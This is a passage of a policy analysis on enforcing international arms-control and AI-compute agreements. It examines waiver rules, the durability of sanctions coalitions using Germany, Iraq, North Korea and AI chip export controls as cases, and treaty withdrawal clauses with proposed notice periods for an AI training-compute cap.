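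A fixed response also needs someone other than the enforcing government to establish the facts. Otherwise officials who want to avoid the penalty can deny the violation, as they did under the Pressler Amendment.

The second remedy is to allow waivers only after a public vote, which makes waiving the penalty more politically damaging for a leader. With the figures above, the enforcer would choose the full response only if the political damage from a waiver exceeded 4. Without a vote, a waiver can pass with little notice. According to Epstein and Kronstadt, the State Department "quietly" told Congress in August 2012 that it intended to waive conditions on aid to Pakistan, including one on nonproliferation. The formal notice followed a month later.

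Votes don't guarantee enforcement, because legislators may want the same cooperation the president wants. Congress approved the long Symington waiver in 1981 and another for 30 months in the winter of 1987–88. But it attached conditions, and because the first waiver had an end date, the administration had to defend its policy again after the Pervez arrest. An AI waiver could work similarly if it named the violation, lasted no more than six months and expired unless legislators voted to renew it.

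Requiring a legislative vote to waive a penalty would restrain the United States more than China, whose legislature does not openly defy the Communist Party leadership. Washington could reasonably refuse a rule that bound only its own president. The treaty could instead require any government that waives a penalty to publish its reasons along with the secretariat's account of the facts. It could also let the other side suspend an equivalent duty until the waiver ends.

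## Keeping sanctions and coalitions in force over years

A penalty has to last until the violator gives in. Most penalties need several states to apply them, and any of those states can tire of enforcement and stop. A member that stays in the coalition gives up trade with the target, plus whatever the target would offer it to leave. That offer tends to improve as an embargo tightens, because a seller with few customers left will give them better terms.

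Sanctions also cost some members more than others. When the UN embargoed Iraq in August 1990, Jordan got most of its oil from Iraq, while the United States could easily buy elsewhere. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state with special economic problems consult the Security Council, and 21 states did so over Iraq, but it doesn't entitle them to compensation. Harm to civilians gives members a respectable reason to leave, and new crises take up ministers' time. If members never agreed on what would end the sanctions, each can decide for itself that the sanctions have done enough.

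| | Germany, 1919–35 | Iraq, 1990–2003 | North Korea, since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | The wartime Allies, in practice mainly Britain and France | All UN members, after a 13–0 Council vote | All UN members, after a unanimous Council vote |
| First defection | The United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 | Jordan, which was importing Iraqi oil again by 1991 | China and Russia openly in May 2022, though evasion began much earlier |
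| Trade or smuggling | No reliable total; almost 1,000 Germans trained at a secret Soviet air base | About $11 billion of illicit income | 1.5 million tons of banned coal exported in 2025 |
| End state | Inspectors left in 1927; Hitler renounced the limits in 1935 | Invasion; no banned stockpiles found | Sanctions still in force, but so is the nuclear programme |

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany at any time. Koch and colleagues describe how Britain and France disagreed about enforcing it. France had suffered most of the war's destruction and wanted every clause applied. Britain wanted the inspectors out within months and worried more about the Soviet Union and French dominance than about a German revival.

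When the Allies jointly threatened to occupy German territory in 1920 and 1921, Germany gave way on most of their demands. In 1923, without Britain, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, and Germany shut out their inspectors for most of the year.

In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training extra volunteers and held too much equipment. Germany then proposed a treaty to secure the borders of western Europe, which France badly wanted. The governments agreed to it at Locarno in October 1925. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland soon afterwards, and the inspectors went home early in 1927 with most of the violations unresolved. The Allies knew about the violations when the inspectors left. A month earlier, the former German head of government Philipp Scheidemann had described them at length in parliament, including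 secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the withdrawal still went ahead on schedule.

The League of Nations took over responsibility for inspections but did nothing. In June 1935, three months after Hitler renounced the limits, Britain agreed that Germany could have a navy 35 per cent as large as its own, including submarines. Germany's concessions in 1920 and 1921 suggest that it would have kept yielding to a united threat of occupation. But that threat also fed German resentment, and British voters probably would not have supported it for fifteen years.

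### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the Security Council kept its embargo on Iraq to make the country disarm. From 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil if the money went into a UN account for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saddam Hussein also sold oil outside the programme and took kickbacks within it. The Iraq Survey Group estimated his illicit income from 1990 to 2003 at $10.9 billion.

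Deals with other governments in the region brought in 73 per cent of Iraq's illicit revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*. Oireachtas (2005), a record of the Irish parliament, gives estimates of $4.45 billion from Jordan, $2.8 billion from Syria and $0.7 billion from Turkey. A UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, arrived at a higher total, estimating $10.99 billion from smuggling and $1.8 billion from abuse of the Oil-for-Food programme, according to ReliefWeb.

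The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says that Council members knew about billions of dollars in illegal sales and punished none of the buyers. Each year the US government exempted Turkey and Jordan from American penalties because it needed both countries. Its aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from a Turkish base.

Saddam also gave out oil vouchers, which holders could resell at a profit. Recipients in Russia, France and China got the most, and those governments pressed hardest to ease the sanctions. The vouchers may not have changed the governments' policies, since Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars and all three governments disliked American air strikes.

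Civilian suffering did more to discredit the sanctions. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000. The best-known measure of the harm came from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which suggested that about half a million more young children had died than earlier trends would have predicted. The hardship was real, but that figure was false, and nobody established this until long after the sanctions had ended. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data and that later surveys had found no such rise.

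The members also disagreed about how the sanctions would end. The Council had promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed, but the Congressional Research Service describes an American strategy of keeping sanctions in place indefinitely to weaken Saddam. That strategy gave him less reason to cooperate.

### Disarmament that looked like failure

By the late 1990s the sanctions on Iraq had few supporters. The *In These Times* article *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?* reports that hawks thought them weak and the left thought them cruel. Inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years.

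By then Iraq had almost no banned weapons. Inspectors had destroyed much of its arsenal, and Iraq had secretly destroyed most of the rest soon after the war, without letting anyone verify it. Saddam went on obstructing inspectors, so governments took the gaps in his records as signs of hidden weapons.

In *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, the American sanctions specialists Cortright and Lopez (1999) argued that sanctions had achieved what they could and that the harm to Iraqis now far outweighed the gains. Five years later they argued that the sanctions had worked. According to Notre Dame News' *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, they credited sanctions with making Iraq accept monitoring, preventing it from rebuilding its defences and blocking imports it needed for banned weapons.

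The effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of the inspections, the lost war and the threat of more bombing. The disarmament might not have lasted, since the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. But the smuggling doesn't show that the embargo failed. Oil-for-Food sold about $64 billion of oil, so on Volcker's figures Saddam's illicit income was roughly a sixth of Iraq's oil earnings under sanctions. The UN controlled how Iraq spent most of the rest.

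Governments had been judging the policy by whether Saddam cooperated and whether he was still in power, and by both measures it was failing. They could have avoided this mistake by stating at the start whether sanctions were meant to remove weapons, keep Iraq from rebuilding them or bring down its government, and what evidence would count as success. Without such a standard, coalition members may abandon a policy that is working, or go to war instead.

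### North Korea since 2006

Sanctions on North Korea cut its trade sharply without disarming it. The Security Council began imposing them after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. Mutalov traces how they grew from a ban on arms and luxury goods to ship inspections in 2009 and much broader measures in 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned coal exports.

North Korean exports fell 86 per cent, from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $243 million in 2018, according to data from South Korea's trade agency reported in Herald Economy's *작년 북한 대외무역 16％ 증가…교역 확대 흐름 재개* (2026). In February 2019 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from the main sanctions. President Trump refused, and that December China and Russia proposed easing some of those sanctions anyway.

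China and Russia openly broke with the rest of the Security Council in May 2022, when they vetoed tighter sanctions on North Korea that the other 13 members supported, as Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022) describes. Russia was by then fighting in Ukraine and would soon need weapons that North Korea could sell. From September 2023, North Korea sent it artillery shells and hundreds of short-range missiles, according to a South Korean intelligence assessment reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026).

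In March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the UN panel of eight experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Security Council Report records that China abstained and every other member voted in favour. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to require yearly renewal, which the United States rejected. A single veto could then have ended them. Because the sanctions had no expiry date, Russia could stop the panel's monitoring but not the sanctions.

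That October, the United States and ten partners set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The Council had ordered every country to send them home by 2019. Their earnings were probably larger than North Korea's official exports of $469 million. The team gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings and included some of their replies. But China and Russia can dismiss its work more easily than that of a UN panel on which both had experts.

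There are other signs of erosion. The Korea Times reports that North Korea's refined oil imports in 2025 were more than seven times the UN limit, and that South Korea, a member of the new team, had imposed no new sanctions of its own since its government changed in June 2025. A human rights group counted 3,756 sightings of large cargo ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The count includes ships carrying any kind of cargo. South Korea's central bank believes that the North's economy is now larger than it was in 2017, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

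The sanctions still restrict North Korea, though. Its official exports in 2025 were about a quarter of their 2017 level, and AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) quotes a South Korean researcher saying that large joint projects with China remain difficult. She also puts China's share of the North's foreign trade at 96 to 98 per cent, so Beijing decides how tight the embargo is. Kim's offer in 2019 suggests that pressure at its strongest might have produced a partial deal, but it would have been much less likely to make him give up weapons he already had.

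Trade figures measure how well members are keeping an embargo, but not whether it is achieving its purpose. Iraq disarmed even though the embargo on it was widely evaded, while North Korea continued its weapons programme after sanctions had sharply cut its official exports. Iraq had lost a war and had inspectors on its territory for most of the 1990s. North Korea had tested a bomb before the sanctions began and expelled its last inspectors in 2009.

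### A small coalition of chip suppliers

An embargo on advanced AI chips would require fewer states to cooperate, because only a few countries supply the parts and machines that are hardest to replace.

| Country | Main contribution | Cooperation with US controls since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chip designs, design software, several kinds of chipmaking machine | Wrote the controls, then relaxed some of them |
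| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most leading AI chips | TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, on American orders |
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | Has never licensed EUV sales to China; restricted more of ASML's older machines from September 2023 |
| Japan | Specialized chemicals and chipmaking machines | Restricted 23 kinds of equipment from July 2023 |
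| South Korea | Most of the high-speed memory in AI chips | Relied largely on American rules; its companies got exemptions for their factories in China |

Iraq needed only one neighbour willing to buy its oil. A country that wants to make leading AI chips needs all of these inputs, so one supplier with a true monopoly can hold it back even if the others break the embargo. If each of four neighbours has a 10 per cent chance of breaking an oil embargo in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent. If the target of a chip embargo needs three monopoly suppliers, each with the same 10 per cent chance of breaking it, the chance that all three do so is 0.1 per cent.

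That calculation assumes each supplier decides independently, which is unrealistic. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and its allies joined partly under that pressure. If Washington gave up, most of them would have little reason to continue. A target can also retaliate against all of them at once.

The chip controls were slow to constrain China. Within about a month of the first American rules, Nvidia was offering China a chip redesigned to fall just below the limits, and the United States took a year to close the gap. Chinese companies also stocked up on chipmaking machines, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the first half of 2024.

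No ally has openly left the coalition so far. The United States, which leads it, was the first member to relax the controls. In 2025, less than three years after the controls started, the Trump administration began trading access to chips for other things.

An embargo weakens as its target learns to make the banned goods itself, even if every member of the coalition keeps enforcing it. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China on older foreign machines. AI chips have been harder to make, and an American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, and that the government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028. The embargo helps this effort by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise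 have bought from Nvidia.

### Retaliation against the weaker members

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and magnets containing them, to any country. Within two months, Ford had closed a Chicago car plant for a week and Suzuki had stopped making one of its models in Japan.

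The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn after it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks. A Dutch or Japanese minister would surely remember these disputes when deciding whether to join a tougher embargo, even though neither was about AI chips.

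China may soon have another way to put pressure on other countries. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. China's best-known models are free to download, so withholding AI would hurt its customers much less than withholding rare earths. The controls could be more useful as a reward, because Beijing could offer licences to countries that stayed out of an American embargo.

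A chip embargo would also work against China but not against the United States. If the United States broke the US-China reference agreement, China couldn't expect Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands to stop supplying American companies. It would have to respond by restricting its own exports, such as rare earths. China would therefore have reason to reject an agreement that made a chip embargo the standard penalty.

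### Chips already delivered

An embargo on food or fuel hurts once stockpiles run out, but chips already delivered keep working for years. Suppose China had a million chips like those in the earlier training example, and 10 per cent of the working chips failed each year after deliveries stopped. Three years later it would still have 729,000 of them working.

If the largest training runs had grown 64-fold by then, as the trend described earlier implies, each would need 2.56 million of these chips for three months. China could still match one by using every chip it had for about ten and a half months. The embargo would slow China at the frontier and leave it few chips for anything else. But it would do almost nothing to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability. With the efficiency gains assumed earlier, the run that once took 40,000 chips would need only 5,000, and China would have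 about 146 times that many.

Chips sold before a violation therefore weaken the embargo that follows, and so do smuggled chips. Renting out computing power in data centres abroad avoids much of this problem, because the owner can cut off a customer the same day. Losing access would hurt Chinese developers only if they depended on those data centres, and Beijing would try to prevent that dependence.

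### Short contests and long limits

A coalition with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting two years, but only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty. A dispute over a hidden training run might end within months, before members tired of enforcing sanctions, but most of the harm might also be done before a chip embargo had much effect. In a dispute that short, governments would need penalties that work immediately, such as cutting off rented computing.

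Sanctions fatigue would return if the limits lasted decades. Chipmakers would press for exceptions each year, ministers who remembered the original danger would leave office, and years without a disaster would make the limits look unnecessary. China would also have time to develop its own chipmaking machines, so the embargo might stop working before the coalition broke up.

Members could at least agree on the conditions for ending an embargo. For instance, deliveries could resume 90 days after inspectors confirmed that the hidden run had stopped and that China had declared the chips used for it. If the embargo instead had to be renewed every year, any member able to block renewal could end it, which is the power Russia sought over the North Korean sanctions. An embargo with no end point would repeat the mistake made in Iraq.

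## Leaving the treaty as the only response

When other countries won't judge a violation or keep up the pressure, the injured state can still leave the treaty on its own, although in a two-party treaty this also frees the violator from its obligations. Violators leave treaties too, usually when inspections or penalties are getting close. Much the same legal rules apply in both cases.

### The lawful ways out

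Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause, and many use the same Cold War formula. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give notice and usually has to describe the events, but nobody else has to agree. For example, a state leaving the NPT must notify the Security Council but doesn't need its approval, as DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) points out.

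| Treaty | Notice | Conditions | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No reason needed; one party's notice ended the treaty for all | Japan, 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2001 |
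| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year | No notice during the first three years | United States, 2019 and 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Extraordinary events; a member at war must stay until the war ends | Nobody |

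Finke (2026) surveyed most of these treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none specifies when the whole agreement should end because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

A state can use the formula even if nobody has wronged it. When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it did not accuse Russia of a breach. President George W. Bush said the treaty was stopping his government from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

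A state can also respond to a breach under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which the United States never ratified but accepts most of as customary law. Article 60 covers material breach, meaning rejecting a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then end the treaty or suspend it "in whole or in part". In a treaty with more than two members, the others can end it only if they all agree. A member especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent member may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty.

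Governments often prefer the withdrawal clause because they can use it without proving a breach. But suspension under Article 60 lets the injured state stop performing some duties without losing the whole treaty.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, leaving is much harder. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave if all the others consent. Article 56 lets it leave without their consent only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the departing party must give a year's notice. Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent had depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke Article 62 if its own breach caused the change.

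Finke thinks an AI agreement might meet the Article 62 test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That argument would probably fail, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty today can foresee this happening. A member worried about an outsider could then leave lawfully only if the other members released it, and might well break the treaty instead.

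### The INF Treaty: exit by the injured party

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The two sides had destroyed all of theirs by 1991. Inspections continued until May 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence.

The dispute that ended the treaty concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain why the dispute was hard to settle. The treaty did not ban missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let the parties test these from fixed launchers on land. According to the United States, Russia flew the 9M729 more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one, and then deployed it on mobile launchers.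 This was a violation only if both launchers had fired the same missile. Russia apparently said that the long-range tests had involved a different missile.

Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion, but never with Russia or the public. American officials first raised the matter privately in 2013. In 2014 they made the accusation public, and President Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin proposing talks. The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, did not discuss it until late 2016. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017 or publicly explain the violation until November 2018.

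Russia denied everything and complained that it had seen no proof. It almost certainly knew which missile the Americans meant, but their secrecy gave it an excuse to avoid the details. The Obama administration also seems to have wanted Russia to admit a violation, even an accidental one, before discussing how to fix it. Russia was unlikely to admit one while it claimed not to know what would satisfy Washington.

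Russia also accused the United States of violations. It objected to the intermediate-range missiles that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests, and to armed drones, which it said were in effect cruise missiles. It had raised both complaints by about 2001, long before the 9M729 dispute. It later objected to the American missile defence site in Romania, which used a land-based version of the Mk-41 launcher. American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the Mk-41, so Russia argued that the land-based launchers could fire them too. The United States denied this and said that all three programmes were lawful.

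### Why Washington left, and what followed

Soon after the public accusation, Acton (2014) argued in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that leaving the treaty would do Moscow "a big favor". Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty denied it weapons it needed, while the United States already had intermediate-range cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Acton proposed offsetting the new missile's advantage instead. The United States could test JLENS, a system of tethered airships carrying radars, in eastern Europe. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could base JLENS there permanently, with more interceptors.

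JLENS was a poor choice. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, where its trailing cable cut power lines, and the programme soon ended. But the idea behind the proposal was sound, because better defences would have made the violation less useful to Russia while keeping Russia bound by the treaty. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile. It also began research on an American missile of the banned type, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody built or flew one. By then, according to American officials, Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

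In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia showed a 9M729 launch canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, pointing out that looking at a missile does not establish its range. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

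Sixteen days later, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41 launcher, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. Washington said the launcher was not the same as the one in Romania, but the test made Russia's complaint look more reasonable. In April 2024, the US Army took a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for an exercise. In November that year, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Reuters reported in October 2025 that, according to Ukraine's foreign minister, Russia had also been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine.

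Withdrawal therefore freed both sides from the treaty. Acton had wrongly expected the treaty to discourage Russia from deploying the missile, but withdrawal also removed the limit on how many such missiles Russia could build. It imposed no extra penalty on Russia for having cheated, so it was at most a restorative measure in Iklé's sense.

Washington also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to punishing Russia. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 an American admiral estimated that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated it if China had been a member. President Trump mentioned China when he announced that he intended to withdraw. Podvig and Woolf conclude that neither Washington nor Moscow was in a position to defend the treaty by the end, so an earlier and smaller penalty might not have saved it. Such a penalty would still have done Russia some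 harm.

### North Korea: exit by the violator

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of bias. On 11 June, a day before the notice expired, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. Under a deal signed the next year, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

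That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Critics answer that the NPT doesn't let a state pause its notice and use the rest ten years later, so North Korea had to give notice again and restate its reasons. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls the exit illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal. DW describes the position as less settled, because most governments treat North Korea as a non-member while some UN documents call its status uncertain. The treaty's members have never decided whether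 North Korea still belongs, and at their later meetings the chair put its nameplate away so that nobody had to rule on the question.

This argument has had little practical effect. If North Korea had given fresh notice in January 2003, it would have been out by April. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council then demanded that it retract its withdrawal. North Korea refused, and sanctions followed. Leaving a treaty, even lawfully, does not cancel a state's responsibility for having broken it. But the other members had no plan for what to do once a known violator gave notice, and in 1993 they had three months' warning.

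### Iran's debate about leaving

Iran has threatened to leave the NPT for much of 2026. Flatoff reports that in March, a month after the American and Israeli attacks began, a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw. In August another member called withdrawal the "best response" to American economic pressure, according to DW. In September the secretary of Iran's top security council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran had not yet decided and that its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026).

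Pressure to leave grew in November. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said its members were ready to pass an exit law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). But the supreme leader has the final say on whether to leave.

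Iran's Foreign Ministry still says the country is committed to the treaty. *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Grenada Chronicle, says inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in early November, while the bombed sites remained closed. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group describes the Bushehr visit as a small gesture that keeps diplomacy going without giving up Iran's leverage over the underground sites. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, says Iran fears that its enemies could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. He also says the IAEA has no established procedure for inspecting bombed facilities.

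Two analysts quoted by DW explain why threatening to leave the treaty may be worth more to Iran than leaving. Shahin Modarres argues that Iran can keep others guessing about its intentions by staying in and limiting inspections, while leaving would look like an open declaration of intent. Behrooz Bayat says others would almost certainly see withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, and that withdrawal could increase the risk of another attack. The three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to prepare one.

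Iran has spent eight months threatening to leave but has not given formal notice, which fits this explanation, although another round of bombing could change its calculation. Iran would have a stronger claim to "extraordinary events" than North Korea did, since two countries have bombed its nuclear sites. Its present position may be worse for the other members than a formal exit in one respect, because they have already lost most of the inspections but have no clear event to respond to.

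### New START: suspension and expiry

Russia took a similar middle course under New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would still respect the limits. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of failing to comply. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data, stopped notifying Russia of missile movements and cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors, describing these steps as reversible countermeasures.

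The United States responded by withholding the kinds of information that Russia was withholding from it. This was milder than leaving the treaty, but it didn't bring the inspections back. Although the warhead limits formally remained until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, for the last three years each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check that the other was complying. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired, but the two governments reached no formal agreement.

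### Why states want a way out

The usual argument for keeping a withdrawal clause, despite this record, is that fewer states would join without one. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why exit clauses should encourage membership. They protect a state if outside circumstances change or other members leave, and a long notice period makes it harder for others to leave suddenly for their own advantage.

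An invented example shows what the insurance is worth. A state is considering a five-year agreement and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its partner will comply. The agreement is worth 6 a year to the state if the partner complies, and costs it 10 a year if the partner cheats. If the state can't leave, the expected value of joining is

5 × (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10) = −2,

so it refuses. If it can leave after one bad year, the expected value is (0.6 × 30) − (0.4 × 10), or 14, and it joins. Each extra year that it must spend with a cheating partner reduces this value by 4. At four years, joining is worth only 2.

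Threatening to leave can also push a partner to comply, but only if the partner wants to keep the treaty. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because it wanted further arms agreements with the United States. Russia had much less to lose from the end of the INF Treaty, so the American threat to leave put little pressure on it.

Long notice also helps because the government may change before the exit takes effect. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. His successor rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days. Trump gave notice again in 2025, so the delay protected the agreement only while a government that wanted to stay was in office.

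In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke calculates that a four-month period would be at the 28th percentile of their sample, so roughly 60 of the 86 agreements require longer notice. The sample is a useful guide to what governments generally accept, but the right length for an AI agreement depends on how quickly a departing state could do something dangerous.

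### Four months' notice for an AI agreement

Finke recommends four months. He has in mind a cap on training compute agreed between China and the NATO countries, with some other states outside it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. The parties could then extend it by two years if they had not agreed on those conditions. Any party could leave early because of extraordinary events.

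The four months are based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was far behind buys enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, and the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Members therefore need to be able to leave within four months to stay ahead. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

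This reasoning holds for threats from outsiders but is much weaker for threats from other members, because a member that leaves already has data centres full of chips. The table shows what it could do with them, assuming a cap of 10²⁶ operations and the same chips as in the earlier training example.

| Chips already installed | Time to reach the cap | Largest run in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 72 days | 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, 1.7 times the cap |
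| 140,000 | 21 days | 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 5.8 times the cap |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 4.1 × 10²⁷ operations, 41 times the cap |

A country with a million chips would probably have them spread over many sites and in use for other work. Even if it could use only half of them for one training run, it would reach about 20 times the cap in four months. More computation doesn't guarantee a proportionally more capable model, but a run of that size would defeat the purpose of the cap.

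A departing state must keep to the cap until its notice expires. If it does, the others can spend the four months preparing to match it, and everyone can start large runs on the same day. But if it secretly started a run on a million chips one month before the notice expired, the run would reach 10²⁷ operations, ten times the cap, before the others could lawfully begin. Inspectors' access during the notice period therefore matters more than the period's exact length. The treaty could require daily checks at large sites as soon as a party gives notice, and release the others immediately if that party shuts inspectors out.

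The US-China reference agreement has no cap, so a state that left would gain only the right to stop declaring its runs. Leaving would be a weak punishment for a hidden Chinese run, because the United States would lose its view of China's other runs and gain mainly secrecy for its own. Under a cap, by contrast, the country with the most chips would gain the most from leaving, and might welcome a violation as a reason to leave.

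### Making exit slower or more costly

A one-year notice period would give the other parties more time to negotiate, prepare or wait for a change of government. But it would also keep them bound by the treaty while an outsider caught up. If the outsider took four months to install 40,000 chips, it could use the other eight months for a single training run 3.4 times the cap.

Negotiators could instead set different notice periods for different reasons. A party might have to give a year's notice if it has changed its mind, but only a month's if an independent panel finds a serious breach or confirms that an outsider is building a large cluster. Without the panel, every departing government would claim the shorter period. The United States or China might still ignore the rule, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty rather than using a clause the other had accepted.

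An AI agreement could also keep inspections going after a state leaves, by putting monitoring in a separate treaty with a longer notice period. The IAEA's standard agreements with NPT members lapse when membership ends, so a state that leaves can lawfully send most of the inspectors home. North Korea expelled its inspectors even before it left, so a legal duty to admit inspectors would not by itself stop a determined violator. But refusing them would breach the monitoring treaty, which would give chip suppliers and countries hosting data centres a reason to stop cooperating.

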